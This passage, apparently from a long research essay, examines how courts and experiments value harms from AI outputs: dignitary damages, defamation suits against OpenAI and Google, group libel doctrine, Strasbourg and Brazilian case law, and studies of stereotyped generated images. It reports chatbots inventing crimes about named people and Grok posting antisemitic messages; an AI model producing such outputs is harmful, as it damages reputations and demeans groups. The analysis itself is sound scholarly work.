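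Under Canada's federal human rights law, the tribunal can award up to C$20,000 for a victim's pain and suffering and, separately, up to another C$20,000 if the discrimination was wilful or reckless. Parliament set both caps in 1998, and they have not risen with prices. Ontario has its own law with no cap, and its tribunal considers both how serious the conduct was and how it affected the particular person.

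The difference can matter for AI because a model that stereotypes by accident could hurt someone as much as a deliberate insult would. The first Canadian award would then be available in full, but the second might not be. A company that ignored repeated warnings could owe more for the same hurt. An estimate of harm should therefore include only the first award.

Court awards are therefore weaker evidence about group standing than they might seem. An employee who shrugs off a demeaning remark may receive very little for injured feelings, even though the remark treated the employee as an inferior. The bands mostly set compensation for experiential harm to one person. They don't set an amount for the harm that concerns Engelmann and Susser, which is that portrayals can stop groups from dealing with one another as peers.

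### From one claimant to millions of viewers

The smallest ordinary award for injury to feelings is £1,300. Multiplying it by the number of people slightly insulted by a picture is a bad way to estimate the total harm, even if the true total is large. For example, if a million women see a picture of a male doctor and each is slightly insulted, the estimate would be £1.3 billion.

In the cases that set the tariff, employers who controlled the claimants' pay and met them every day singled them out for worse treatment because of who they were. A woman looking at a generated picture of a doctor experiences something much milder, and she can close the window. Cases as mild as hers do not reach tribunals, or fail there, so the awards provide no information about harms worth less than £1,300. English libel law deliberately excludes minor cases by requiring claimants, since the Defamation Act 2013,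 to show that a statement caused or is likely to cause serious harm to their reputation.

European data protection law more readily allows compensation for small injuries. Austria's postal service had used an algorithm to guess people's politics, and it linked one man to a party whose views he rejected. He was offended and asked for €1,000, although the post had not passed the guess on to anyone. In *UI v Österreichische Post* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a claimant must show damage as well as a breach of the law, but that the damage need not be serious. In November 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested about €100, less than a tenth of the lowest Vento figure, for a Facebook user who had lost control of personal data in a mass leak. That sum would still compensate an identified person for the leak of their own data, but it is a better guide than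 the Vento bands to how judges price an impersonal wrong that affects millions.

Someone who uses an image generator every day may see hundreds of stereotyped pictures. Tribunals assess the overall effect of a campaign of harassment rather than making a separate award for each act. The top of the upper band is only 48 times the bottom of the lower band, whether there were 50 incidents or 500. If distress from stereotyped pictures builds up in a similar way, multiplying a monetary value per picture by the number of pictures will overstate it.

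Libel damages go to the person the statement is about, not to its readers. A newspaper that defames one man to a million readers pays him one award, though a large readership increases it. A million views of a stereotyped picture may include many by the same people, and many of the viewers will not belong to the group in the picture. The number of views is therefore the wrong multiplier for dignitary harm, though it may be the right one for changes in viewers' beliefs.

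Courts and tribunals do sometimes multiply an award by the number of people harmed. In 2016 the Canadian Human Rights Tribunal found that the government had discriminated against First Nations children on reserves by underfunding their child welfare services. In 2019 it ordered the government to pay the maximum of C$40,000 to each child whom officials had unnecessarily removed from home as a result. A later settlement, which also resolved related class actions, came to about C$23 billion for more than 300,000 people. The total was enormous because so many people had each suffered a grave injury. Like the US Supreme Court in *TransUnion*, the tribunal limited compensation to people who had themselves been harmed, and did not extend it to every First Nations person for belonging to a group that the government had treated with contempt.

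### Lawsuits over what AI systems say about named people

Defamation is the dignitary tort that plaintiffs have most often alleged against AI companies. In May 2025, *Walters v. OpenAI* became the first such American case to be decided on the evidence. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation. ChatGPT invented an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled the foundation's money. Riehl established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

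Eric Goldman's blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025) sets out the three independent grounds on which the Georgia court rejected Walters's claim. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position, after several warnings about errors, would not have taken the output as fact. Second, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless, let alone that it knew of the falsehood or was reckless about it. Third, he admitted that he had suffered no damage. The law firm Loeb & Loeb (2025) reports that Walters argued the court should presume damages because ChatGPT had accused him of a crime. The court thought his admission ruled that out, and the rule from *Gertz* was a further obstacle because the accusation concerned a public matter.

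Walters had an unusually weak case because only one person read the story, and that person did not believe it. Tedone (2026), a London lawyer, expects that a claimant with the same facts would struggle to meet the English test of serious harm. Tedone also notes that a chatbot's answers vary from user to user, so a claimant may be unable to prove how many people saw a given falsehood.

Robby Starbuck, an American conservative activist, has got further with a suit against Google. The complaint lists 22 statements by Google's AI tools between August and October 2025, including false claims of sexual assault and of a criminal record. Google asked a Delaware court to dismiss the suit, but Judge Adams refused in July 2026 (*Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026). Adams accepted for now an allegation that 2,843,917 people had received false statements about Starbuck, although the figure came from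 Google's own chatbot and Starbuck will have to prove it later.

The ruling also shows how much the rules on presumed damages vary by state. Delaware doesn't require proof of financial loss for certain grave accusations. Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, requires every plaintiff to prove some damage, but emotional distress is enough. Starbuck had said he feared violent reprisals, so Adams found the claim could go ahead under either state's law.

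Other plaintiffs are at a similar stage. In September 2026 a federal judge in Illinois let James Keene, a former FBI operative, proceed with part of his suit against Google. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), Keene alleges that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, described him as serving a life sentence for murder. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota company, told Google that false statements had cost it $24.7 million in 2024, and the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reports that a federal judge returned its case to the state courts. Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian musician, is seeking C$1.5 million over an AI Overview that allegedly presented him as a convicted sex offender. A First Nation had cancelled one of his concerts, according to techhelp.ca's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims*.

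A Munich court ruled in 2026 that Google's AI Overviews are the company's own words, according to *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). The order is a temporary injunction that stops Google from repeating false claims linking two publishers to scams (UTS, 2026), so it does not set damages for the injury.

No American court had awarded damages over a chatbot's statements by October 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by PPC Land, and the American suits described here have not produced an award since. Even a large award might be poor evidence of how courts value dignity. Wolf River is seeking damages for lost contracts, so a jury that accepted its figures would be valuing electrical work. Starbuck's distress is more relevant, but it arises from accusations that one named person committed rape and other crimes, which are very different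 from a biased set of portraits.

### When nobody is named and nobody meant it

Adams lists five elements of defamation under Delaware law: a defamatory statement, publication to a third party, a reference to the plaintiff, a third party's understanding that the statement is defamatory, and injury. Suppose that a dark-skinned man sues over the "felon" portraits from Stable Diffusion XL. He could easily prove publication, since other people have seen the pictures, but the other elements would be difficult. A picture of an imaginary felon isn't a statement about any real person, so it is hard to call it false. It doesn't refer to him, and courts seldom let one member of a large group sue over a statement about the group. He could testify to any insult he felt, but he would have trouble proving that anybody thought less of him because of the pictures.

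Whether a sexual image can support a defamation claim depends largely on whether it depicts an identifiable person. Ross (2026), in *Pornographic Deepfakes and Ugly Social Facts*, argues that sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake images of real people, often satisfy the basic elements of defamation because they communicate a falsehood about an identifiable woman. The same generator could produce thousands of degrading pictures of invented women without giving any woman a defamation claim.

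The other gap concerns intention, because an American public figure must prove that the defendant knew a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was. Adams points out that particular people in the company must have had this state of mind. Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Defamation Machine*, asks whether a computer system can know or mean anything, but adds that lawyers don't have to settle that philosophical question first, since they already treat corporations as capable of libel. Tenzer (2023), in *Defamation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, is more confident that existing law is adequate, because people build these systems and other people repeat their output.

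A warning can help show that a company knew about the problem. Starbuck alleges that Google's lawyers had received two letters about false statements before any of the 22 outputs appeared. Published audits might do something similar for stereotypes, since a company that has read one can hardly deny knowing what its model tends to draw. But a plaintiff would still have to show that an output contained a false statement about them.

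Some laws don't require intent. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, unwanted conduct related to race, sex or certain other characteristics can be harassment if it has the effect of violating someone's dignity. Tribunals consider how the victim perceived the conduct and whether it was reasonable for it to have that effect. If an employer made staff use a chatbot that kept producing racist jokes, an employee might therefore have a claim, and the Vento bands would apply to any award. Someone who met the same jokes on a public website would have no employer to sue, so the relationship between the parties matters more in such cases than whether anyone intended the harm.

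Claims by individuals may be the wrong way to address these harms. Edwards and Binns (2024), in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, argue that libel law focuses on damages and does little to prevent further falsehoods. They see more promise in people's rights under data protection law to correct or erase information about themselves, though these rights also belong to individuals.

Courts have occasionally awarded money in cases with no identifiable victim. In 2013 an Italian lawyer said on the radio that he would never hire a gay person at his firm, which was not recruiting at the time. A court in Bergamo ordered him to pay €10,000 to an association of lawyers that defends LGBTI rights. The Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed in 2020 that national law may allow such awards if the remark has a real connection to hiring. The lawyer could have acted on his remark by refusing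 to hire gay applicants, but an image generator does not make hiring decisions about the people it depicts.

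## Group libel and the status of whole groups

Group libel is the defamation of a whole social group rather than a named person. Most legal systems do not let members of a large group sue for it. Some have made exceptions, and the arguments for and against those exceptions also apply to generated stereotypes.

### The group-size rule

*U.S.A. Confidential*, a book of gossip and exposés by the journalists Jack Lait and Lee Mortimer, claimed that some models at the Neiman-Marcus department store in Dallas were call girls, that the saleswomen were cheaper and more fun, and that most of the men's sales staff were gay, which was a damaging accusation in 1952. The store, all nine models, 15 of the 25 salesmen and 30 of the 382 saleswomen sued Lait and Mortimer. The two men asked the court to dismiss the salesmen's and saleswomen's claims because the book had not identified any of them.

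In *Neiman Marcus v. Lait* (1952), Judge Irving Kaufman let the salesmen's libel claim continue and dismissed the saleswomen's. He reasoned that an accusation against most of a small group casts suspicion on every member, but that no reasonable reader would think a remark about 382 women referred to any one of them. Earlier courts had allowed claims by members of groups of four coroners, 12 hospital doctors and 12 radio editors, and had refused one on behalf of all the taxi drivers in Washington. Group size did not always decide the outcome, since a court had also rejected a claim by the owners of downtown parking lots in Washington, of whom there were only 10 to 12.

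The book qualified its accusation against the salesmen with the word "most" but did not qualify its accusation against the saleswomen. None of the saleswomen had a legal claim, even though the insult to them was more sweeping and covered 15 times as many people. This makes sense if libel law exists to protect individual reputations, because a reader is less likely to think worse of a particular person when the accusation covers hundreds. But it is a poor guide to total harm, because a small loss of respect for each of 382 women could add up to more than a large loss for one man. An insult to all women or all Black Americans falls outside libel law altogether.

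### Riesman's case and *Beauharnais*

David Riesman, a law professor and later a well-known sociologist, had argued for group libel laws ten years earlier in *Democracy and Defamation*, a series of articles in the *Columbia Law Review*. The Nazis had used lies about Jews as a political weapon, and Riesman thought that a law designed to protect an individual's reputation could not counter this. Insults to groups were old, he wrote, but politics now depended on mass opinion, which propagandists could manipulate with "calculated falsehood and vilification". So he saw group libel as a danger to democracy as well as to the people it targeted. An image generator's stereotypes can be as systematic as propaganda, but nobody designed them to win power.

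The US Supreme Court quoted Riesman in *Beauharnais v. Illinois* (1952). Joseph Beauharnais, president of the White Circle League, had organised volunteers to hand out leaflets in Chicago. The leaflets called on the city to stop Black people from moving into white neighbourhoods and associated them with rape, robbery, guns and marijuana. A 1917 Illinois law banned publications that portrayed "depravity, criminality, unchastity, or lack of virtue" in people of any race or religion and exposed them to contempt. The law covered pictures, films and plays. A jury convicted Beauharnais, and he was fined $200.

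The Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four. Writing for the majority, Justice Felix Frankfurter pointed to more than a century of racial violence in Illinois and held that the legislature could reasonably blame racist propaganda for some of it. Apart from the violence, he reasoned, legislators could reasonably believe that a person's job, education and dignity depend as much on the reputation of their racial or religious group as on their own merits. If so, an attack on the group harms its members even when it names none of them.

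Frankfurter wrote that the Court was not competent to confirm or deny what social scientists claimed about this belief, and that judges should therefore leave the choice to legislators. *Beauharnais* is often cited for the idea that group reputation matters to individuals, but it provides no evidence of how much.

In his defence, Beauharnais offered to prove that crime was more frequent in districts where many Black people lived. The trial judge refused to hear the evidence, and the Supreme Court agreed that it would not have been enough, because Illinois accepted truth as a defence only if the publisher also had good motives. People who defend a skewed image model by citing crime or employment statistics make a similar argument.

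Justice Hugo Black dissented, arguing that criminal libel had always concerned false and malicious charges against individuals, never against "huge groups". He thought the Illinois law was broad enough to ban many of the world's great books, and warned minorities who welcomed the decision that another such victory might undo them. He feared that states would use the same power against people campaigning for equality.

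American law has since moved towards Black's position. Illinois repealed its statute in 1961. *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) gave critics of public officials strong protection against libel claims, and *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992) struck down a city ban on symbols, such as burning crosses, that provoke anger on grounds of race. FIRE's page on *Beauharnais v. Illinois* lists later cases including *Snyder v. Phelps*, which protected the Westboro Baptist Church's hateful speech, and *Matal v. Tam*, which struck down a ban on registering disparaging trademarks. The Court has never overruled *Beauharnais*, but the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Beauharnais v. Illinois (1952)* concludes that the decision may retain "little if any force".

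### Waldron and public assurance

The best-known modern defence of group libel law is *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012), by the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron. Waldron uses "dignity" to mean a person's basic social standing as someone whom others must treat as an equal in ordinary life. In a decent society, he argues, people can rely on this standing when they walk down the street, take their children to school or go into shops, without wondering whether they will have to prove that they belong there. He calls this confidence "assurance" and the people who enjoy it "members of society in good standing".

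Group defamation attacks that assurance. A poster that describes Muslims as terrorists and tells people not to serve them warns Muslims that they are less welcome than they thought. It also tells other bigots that they are not alone. Waldron is mainly concerned with the harm to individual Muslims rather than to the group as an entity. The poster harms them by attaching a disgrace to a characteristic they share.

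Waldron separates this from offence. He thinks the law should not protect people from hurt feelings, even very painful ones, though anyone who loses their assurance will probably be distressed as well. His theory is about standing rather than experiential harm, so a survey that measured only how upset people were would miss what he cares about. Researchers might do better to ask people whether they expect shopkeepers, teachers and the police to treat them as equals, but Waldron doesn't propose a measure.

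Waldron compares group defamation to pollution. One car's exhaust does no noticeable harm, but the exhaust from millions of cars does, so governments regulate each car. The comparison suits generative AI, where a single picture matters little but a pattern across many pictures may matter a great deal. It also suggests measuring the harm by estimating the total concentration of demeaning material in public life, and then the share that comes from generated content. But researchers can measure how lead from exhaust affects the body at different doses, and nobody has comparable measurements of how demeaning material affects people's assurance that they will be treated as equals.

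Waldron is most concerned about lasting, visible material, such as posters, leaflets and websites, with the message that some people don't belong. The antisemitic messages Grok posted on X in July 2025 are close to his central case. His theory fits pictures of male doctors much less well, because they don't suggest that anyone should exclude women from hospitals or shops, and most users see them in private.

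### Causing and constituting subordination

Waldron's argument still seems to depend on how seeing the poster affects people's confidence. In *Speech Acts and Unspeakable Acts* (1993), the philosopher Rae Langton describes a more direct connection. Besides causing subordination by leading people to treat a group as inferior, speech can constitute subordination when the act of speaking itself puts the group in an inferior position.

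Langton's example is a law in apartheid South Africa that denied Black people the vote. Enacting it ranked them as inferior, made discrimination against them legitimate and took away an important power. A researcher could know that the law had done harm without observing how white South Africans behaved afterwards. Like Corvi and colleagues, she builds on J. L. Austin's theory of speech acts.

Langton adds the condition that the speaker must have authority. When a tennis umpire calls a ball out, it is out for the purposes of the game, but a spectator's shout of "out" has no such effect. Langton was defending the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon's claim that pornography subordinates women, and she accepted that this depends partly on whether viewers treat pornography as an authority about sex. The philosopher Leslie Green replied that pornography lacks the authority to rank anyone because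 most social institutions look down on it.

AI systems differ widely in their authority. A model that screens job applicants for an employer can lower someone's position just by labelling them unsuitable, though that is usually an allocative harm. People consult chatbots for facts, so chatbots have some influence over what users accept as true. Warnings about errors can weaken that influence, as in Mark Walters's failed claim against OpenAI. An image generator used to illustrate a birthday card has hardly any authority.

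This is a problem for the claim that representational harm occurs as soon as a system produces a stereotype. A picture without authority cannot lower a group's standing the way a law can. It may still make people think less of the group, but showing that requires evidence about the people who see the picture.

### Objections to group libel laws

Many critics of these laws accept that hateful speech does harm. Ronald Dworkin, in a foreword to the collection *Extreme Speech and Democracy* (2009), argued that a majority may impose its laws on a minority only if everyone has had a chance to speak against them. He concluded that a state that silences racists weakens its justification for making them obey laws against discrimination. Waldron replies that legitimacy comes in degrees. Britain bans speech that stirs up racial hatred, but people there can still argue against discrimination law in moderate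 language, and few would say that Britain has lost the right to enforce that law.

Robert Post, an American constitutional scholar, objected in *Racist Speech, Democracy, and the First Amendment* (1991) that what it means to belong to a group is itself a matter for public debate. Women disagree about what being a woman involves, and Muslims disagree about Islam. A judge who rules that a portrayal defames one of these groups must first decide what the group is really like, and so takes a side in that debate. An AI company that wants to replace a stereotyped picture of a group with a correct one faces the same difficulty.

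C. Edwin Baker, another American legal scholar, objected on grounds of autonomy. He argued that people express their own values when they speak, and that a state that respects them must let them do so even when those values are racist. He also argued that listeners decide for themselves what to believe, so a speaker is less responsible for what listeners do than someone who hits a person or takes their property is for the harm that results.

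These arguments are weaker against rules about a model's defaults, because a default picture seldom expresses anyone's considered opinion. A user who types "a doctor" has not asked for a man, and the company probably never decided to draw one. Baker himself gave little protection to commercial speech, because he thought market pressure determined its content more than any speaker's values did. The arguments are much stronger when a user asks for something specific. A novelist who wants a racist character to talk like a racist has something to say, and a rule that stopped the model from writing the dialogue would restrict the novelist.

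In *American Booksellers Association v. Hudnut* (1985), an American appeals court struck down an Indianapolis ordinance against pornography, even though it accepted that pornography does harm. The ordinance, based on MacKinnon's work with the writer Andrea Dworkin, defined pornography as the graphic, sexually explicit subordination of women. Judge Frank Easterbrook accepted that depictions of subordination tend to perpetuate it, and that women's lower status leads to lower pay, insults at work and at home, and violence. But he wrote that these effects simply demonstrated the power of pornography as speech, and that a government that could ban speech for having such power could control the whole culture. The Supreme Court affirmed the ruling in 1986 without hearing argument.

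Easterbrook's concession is weaker evidence than it sounds, because he had not weighed the research himself. He explained in a footnote that judges must accept a legislature's view of disputed facts if there is evidence for it. But *Hudnut* does rule out the common inference that a portrayal must be fairly harmless if American law permits it.

### Tests of severity in Strasbourg and Ottawa

Courts that do recognise a wrong to groups have had to decide how bad a portrayal must be to count as one. In *Aksu v. Turkey* (2012), a Roma man complained to the European Court of Human Rights about an academic book on Roma in Turkey and two dictionaries with insulting definitions of "Gypsy". The court held that negative stereotyping of a group, if it reaches "a certain level", can affect its members' private life, which the European Convention on Human Rights protects. It accepted that the publications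 had affected the man's private life even though they had not singled him out. But he lost, because the Turkish courts had properly weighed his rights against the author's freedom of expression.

In *Aksu*, the court did not explain how to tell whether stereotyping had reached the required level. Várnagy (2021) notes that it decided three more cases before setting out the relevant factors. It did so in two judgments about Volen Siderov, the leader of the Bulgarian far-right party Ataka. In *Budinova and Chaprazov v. Bulgaria*, two Roma journalists complained that the Bulgarian courts had refused to act on his statements about Roma. In *Behar and Gutman v. Bulgaria* (2021), two Jewish women made the same complaint about books in which he had denied the Holocaust and accused Jews of plotting to enslave other peoples.

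The court listed three sets of factors:

- the group's characteristics, including its size, its vulnerability, any history of stigma and its position in society
- the content of the statements, especially how far they convey a negative stereotype of the whole group
- the form, context and reach of the statements, the status of their author, and whether they touch a core part of the group's identity and dignity

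No factor always outweighs the others, and the political climate can matter too. In the Jewish women's case, nearly every factor favoured the women except reach, since Siderov's books did not seem to have circulated widely. But he later came second in a presidential election, and the court reasoned that this must have made his earlier statements more notorious. A text can therefore become more severe after publication if its author becomes more prominent.

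The court found that Bulgaria had violated the women's rights. They had asked for €1,000 each, but the court held that the finding was sufficient compensation and awarded them only €2,762.53 for legal costs and postage. Like nominal damages in America, this ruling doesn't put a value on the harm. The women had not sought damages in Bulgaria because they thought a declaration and an apology were better remedies.

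Canada's Supreme Court set a high threshold for hate speech in *Saskatchewan (Human Rights Commission) v. Whatcott* (2013). William Whatcott had delivered flyers attacking gay people to homes in Regina and Saskatoon. Saskatchewan's human rights law prohibited any representation that exposed people to hatred, or that "ridicules, belittles or otherwise affronts the dignity of" a protected group. The court upheld the ban on hatred but struck out the words about ridicule and dignity. It defined hatred as extreme feelings of detestation and vilification, and asked whether a reasonable person who knew the context would expect the flyers to expose gay people to such hatred. It found that two of the four flyers did, and restored awards totalling C$7,500 to two people who had received those two.

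The *Whatcott* test is based on the likely effect on other people's attitudes, and doesn't require proof that anyone's attitude changed or that the author intended to change it. The words that the court removed from the law describe most representational harms better than the words it kept, because a picture can belittle a group without making any reasonable person detest that group.

### Collective awards in Brazil

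Brazilian courts can award collective moral damages, which compensate society or a group for an injury to its values or dignity. Prosecutors and associations bring the cases, and the money usually goes to a public fund. In 2008 a court in Rio de Janeiro ordered Sony Music to pay R$300,000 over a song by the comedian Tiririca that mocked a Black woman's hair and smell. By 2011 interest and inflation had raised the sum to about R$1.2 million. In 2015 a Rio judge ordered Jair Bolsonaro, then a congressman, to pay R$150,000 for homophobic remarks on television.

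These awards come closer than any others to putting a price on a demeaning portrayal of a whole group. But Sony owed R$1.2 million when Brazil had roughly 50 million Black and mixed-race women, which is about two centavos each, or less than a British penny. The lowest Vento band starts at £1,300, and no plausible difference between a song and workplace discrimination explains so large a gap. Brazilian judges set these sums by considering how serious the conduct was, what the defendant can afford and what might deter others. They do not multiply an amount by the number of people in the group.

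These sums show that a court can treat a song as a wrong to a group without evidence from each member, which American courts generally refuse to do. They don't indicate how much harm each person suffered.

### Where European discrimination law applies

*Generative Discrimination* (Hacker, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, 2024) examines whether European Union discrimination law covers generated content. This law has an advantage over libel law because it bans direct discrimination, indirect discrimination and harassment regardless of intent. Its main limit is that it covers only certain parts of life, mainly work and services offered to the public. Protection is narrower in services, where EU rules cover ethnicity and sex but not religion or sexual orientation, though some countries have added these in their own laws.

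If a shop's chatbot told a customer that employers should not hire gay people, EU law would treat the statement as direct discrimination only if it had a real link to an employer's hiring policy and could influence hiring. The same test applied to the Italian lawyer's remark on the radio. Hacker and colleagues conclude that a chatbot's remark would normally fail both conditions, unless the employer used the chatbot for recruitment.

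Harassment law is more promising. EU rules, like British ones, cover unwanted conduct that violates someone's dignity, but they also require the conduct to create a hostile or degrading environment. One remark in a private chat may seem too small to create such an environment, and a German court held in 2009 that xenophobic graffiti in a workplace toilet had not done so. Hacker and colleagues argue that chatbots are different because conversation is the service itself, and because a model that has insulted one user will probably insult others. They want courts to presume this repetition unless the company proves that the remark was a freak event. The argument is reasonable, but they found hardly any case law on AI and discrimination to test it against.

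They think the law also covers some classification errors. In 2015 Google's photo software labelled pictures of two Black people as gorillas, which they regard as harassment. They suggest that other Black people could also bring claims if the effect on them was serious enough. This would avoid the group-size rule, but only for insults as serious as this one.

Hacker and colleagues argue that most stereotypes fall outside the law. A claim that men are more boring than women, for example, is not hostile enough to be harassment and doesn't deny anyone a job or service. Pictures that show nearly all chief executives as white men might influence hiring, but a claimant would struggle to prove it. Hacker and colleagues call these "hard cases" and want the law to require testing of models and to make developers liable as well as the companies that deploy their systems.

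American discrimination law covers even less. Xiang (2024) finds in *Fairness & Privacy in an Age of Generative AI* that it offers no direct protection against representational harms. Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024) write in *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* that the law works well when a model decides whom to hire or lend to, but that much generated text and imagery doesn't correspond to any such decision.

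### Three outputs compared

The Strasbourg factors were designed for human speakers, but they can help compare generated outputs. Suppose an image generator draws 100 doctors, all of them men; a chatbot, asked for a story about a Roma family, makes them all thieves and fills it with slurs the user did not request; and another chatbot, asked who died in the Nazi genocides, gives a long answer that never mentions Roma.

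| Factor | 100 male doctors | Story full of slurs | Answer that omits Roma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability of the group | Moderate: a large group with a history of exclusion from medicine | High | High |
| Content | No hostile statement | Extreme negative stereotype | No statement about Roma, but the gap concerns a core part of their history |
| Reach | Wide if most users get similar pictures | One reader, unless the model repeats it or someone posts it | Wide if the model usually gives this answer |
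| Authority of the source | Low | Low, since it is fiction | Higher, since the user wanted facts |
| Likely to pass the Strasbourg threshold? | No | Possibly, if it spread | Doubtful |

The story is the clearest wrong. Its content resembles the Ataka brochure that the court considered in an earlier case, *Panayotova and Others v. Bulgaria* (2019). The brochure portrayed Roma as exceptionally prone to crime and depravity. Under Hacker and colleagues' analysis, the story could also be harassment in a public service. The assessment would change if the user had asked for the slurs, because the user could hardly call them unwanted, and a serious novel about persecution might need them. If that user then posted the story as propaganda, the user would be the author whose status and motives mattered most.

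The pictures of doctors make the weakest case on content, because no single picture is demeaning and a court that looked at them one at a time would find nothing to condemn. Yet their reach could be thousands of times that of the story. The Strasbourg test includes reach among its factors, but it has no rule for deciding how many mild portrayals are as serious as one vicious one. It also produces only a yes or a no, so it doesn't measure how far below the threshold the pictures fall.

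The omission is the hardest to judge. European judges treat some explicit forms of erasure as very serious. The Strasbourg court regards Holocaust denial as an attack on Jews, and in *Perinçek v. Switzerland* (2015) it accepted that denying the Armenian genocide affected Armenians' dignity, though it protected the speaker. An answer that merely leaves out the Roma does not deny that they were killed. Liu and colleagues would compare it with a good answer. The case for calling it erasure is strong, because the user had asked who died and the Nazis murdered hundreds of thousands of Roma.

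Two German rulings described by Hacker and colleagues suggest when judges will treat leaving a group out as a legal wrong. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice rejected a complaint from a woman whose bank used only the masculine word for "customer" on its forms, because ordinary usage included women and she had suffered no disadvantage. In 2021 a Frankfurt court ruled against the railway company Deutsche Bahn, whose online shop made customers choose between "Mr" and "Ms". The court called this direct discrimination because a non-binary customer had to deny their identity to buy a ticket. On that reasoning, the Roma reader of the chatbot's answer would probably have no claim, since the answer leaves Roma out of history but doesn't make the reader do anything.

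## Experiments that expose people to stereotyped outputs

Experiments can measure how stereotyped outputs affect people's attitudes, whereas Canada's Supreme Court, in ruling on William Whatcott's flyers, asked what effect a reasonable person would expect them to have on readers' attitudes. Researchers randomly assign people to see either a stereotyped output or something else, then ask everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups' answers that is too large to be due to chance must come from the output. Most of these experiments concern gender, and a typical session lasts 10 to 20 minutes.

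### Mistaken ovens

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) introduced the distinction between pragmatic and experiential harm in *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes* and tried to measure both. They studied software that finds objects in photographs, like the search function in a phone's photo album. Such software sometimes reports an object that isn't there. Mistakenly reporting an oven in a picture of a woman reinforces a stereotype, while the same mistake in a picture of a man violates one.

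They first asked 80 Americans which of 80 everyday objects people associate with women or with men. A majority saw a stereotype in only 13 of the objects, including handbags and trucks. Nobody saw one in keyboards, although earlier researchers had treated a link between keyboards and men as an example of stereotyping.

Researchers tested for pragmatic harm by showing 600 people a page of eight search results. In one version, the search term was "oven" and the software had wrongly found ovens in three pictures of women. In another, the three errors were in pictures of men. As a control, the third version used the same pictures as the first and changed only the search term, to "bowl". The researchers also ran a version with hair dryers and toothbrushes.

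Participants then wrote tags and captions for new pictures of men and women, a job that online workers often do for AI companies. After looking at the page again, they answered questions about who uses ovens, who keeps house, how warm and competent women are and how they felt about women. They also took a short test of benevolent sexism, the attitude that women are delicate and need men's protection. Wang and colleagues found no statistically significant change in beliefs, attitudes or behaviour.

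The pages may still have had a small effect. With about 200 people in each group, the experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a *d* of about 0.28, and a lower chance once the researchers corrected for the number of questions they asked. A moderate effect from one page is therefore unlikely, but the experiment would probably have missed a *d* of 0.1.

They did find experiential harm. Another 100 people rated how personally harmful they found each kind of error, from 0 (not at all) to 9 (extremely). Women rated stereotype-reinforcing errors 1.06 points higher than neutral errors (95 per cent confidence interval 0.64 to 1.47). Men rated them only 0.18 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

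These ratings may not measure hurt. The researchers liken the task to reading about an AI system's errors in the news, which is different from finding one in your own photo album. Participants also rated the errors' harm to society nearly the same as the harm to themselves, so some may have been expressing disapproval rather than reporting a feeling. A later study of 300 people asked more specifically about feeling upset, irritated, ashamed or distressed. The gap between stereotype-reinforcing and neutral errors was smaller for women than in the earlier study, at 0.67 points, and men now showed a gap of 0.33.

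### Implicit bias after seeing generated pictures

People may hide their prejudices from researchers or be unaware of them, so psychologists also use indirect tests. The best known is the Implicit Association Test, which measures how fast people sort words by pressing keys. If someone sorts faster when words for men share a key with "genius" and "brilliant" than when words for women do, psychologists take this as a sign that the person associates men with brilliance.

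Sim, Brigham and colleagues (2025), in *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias*, used a test of this kind in three studies with 1,881 participants in total. The researchers told participants they were trying out a new image generator. Participants picked 12 occupations from a menu, six stereotypically female and six stereotypically male, and saw four pictures for each. Stable Diffusion XL generated all the pictures, but the researchers controlled how many showed women. Control groups saw only pictures of objects such as books and DVDs, and one group took the test without seeing any pictures.

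The table gives the average scores. Zero means no association, and a higher score means a stronger association between men and brilliance.

| What participants saw | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pictures | – | 0.18 | – |
| Objects only | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Four stereotyped pictures per occupation | 0.18 | – | – |
| Three stereotyped pictures out of four | 0.15 | – | – |
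| Two women and two men | 0.22 | – | 0.17 |
| Four pictures against the stereotype | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The stereotyped pictures did not raise implicit bias. In the first study, pictures that went against the stereotype, such as four female physicists, reduced bias compared with seeing only objects (*d* = 0.29). In the second, people who saw these pictures showed significantly less bias than people who saw no pictures, but not significantly less than people who saw objects. In the third, the effect disappeared.

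Sim and colleagues suggest that participants in the third study may have been worn out by news about diversity, because it ran in February 2025, soon after a presidential inauguration. They have no direct evidence for this, and a chance result in the first study is a simpler explanation. Averaging the three comparisons with the objects-only groups gives a reduction of about 0.11, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly −0.01 to 0.24. The abstract reports the reduction but not the failure to replicate it.

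None of the pictures in the first study changed people's answers when they were asked directly whether men are more likely to be geniuses. People who used image generators more often did express more sexist views, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.21 in the second study. Years of seeing stereotyped pictures could explain this, but frequent users may also differ from other people in many ways unrelated to the pictures.

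### Pictures as evidence about who does a job

Pictures have a clearer effect when researchers ask for a factual estimate. AlDahoul and colleagues, whose audit found men in most of Stable Diffusion XL's pictures of professionals, also ran four survey experiments. Participants looked at six generated pictures, described each person and then estimated a percentage. The four questions concerned:

- the share of White people among American chefs, dietitians or journalists
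- the share of men among accountants, mathematical scientists or tailors
- the share of Middle Eastern men who have beards
- the share of Middle Eastern women who cover their heads

Some participants saw uniform sets of pictures from the original model, such as six male accountants. Others saw mixed sets from versions the researchers had modified to produce more variety. For each question, another 135 people answered without seeing any pictures.

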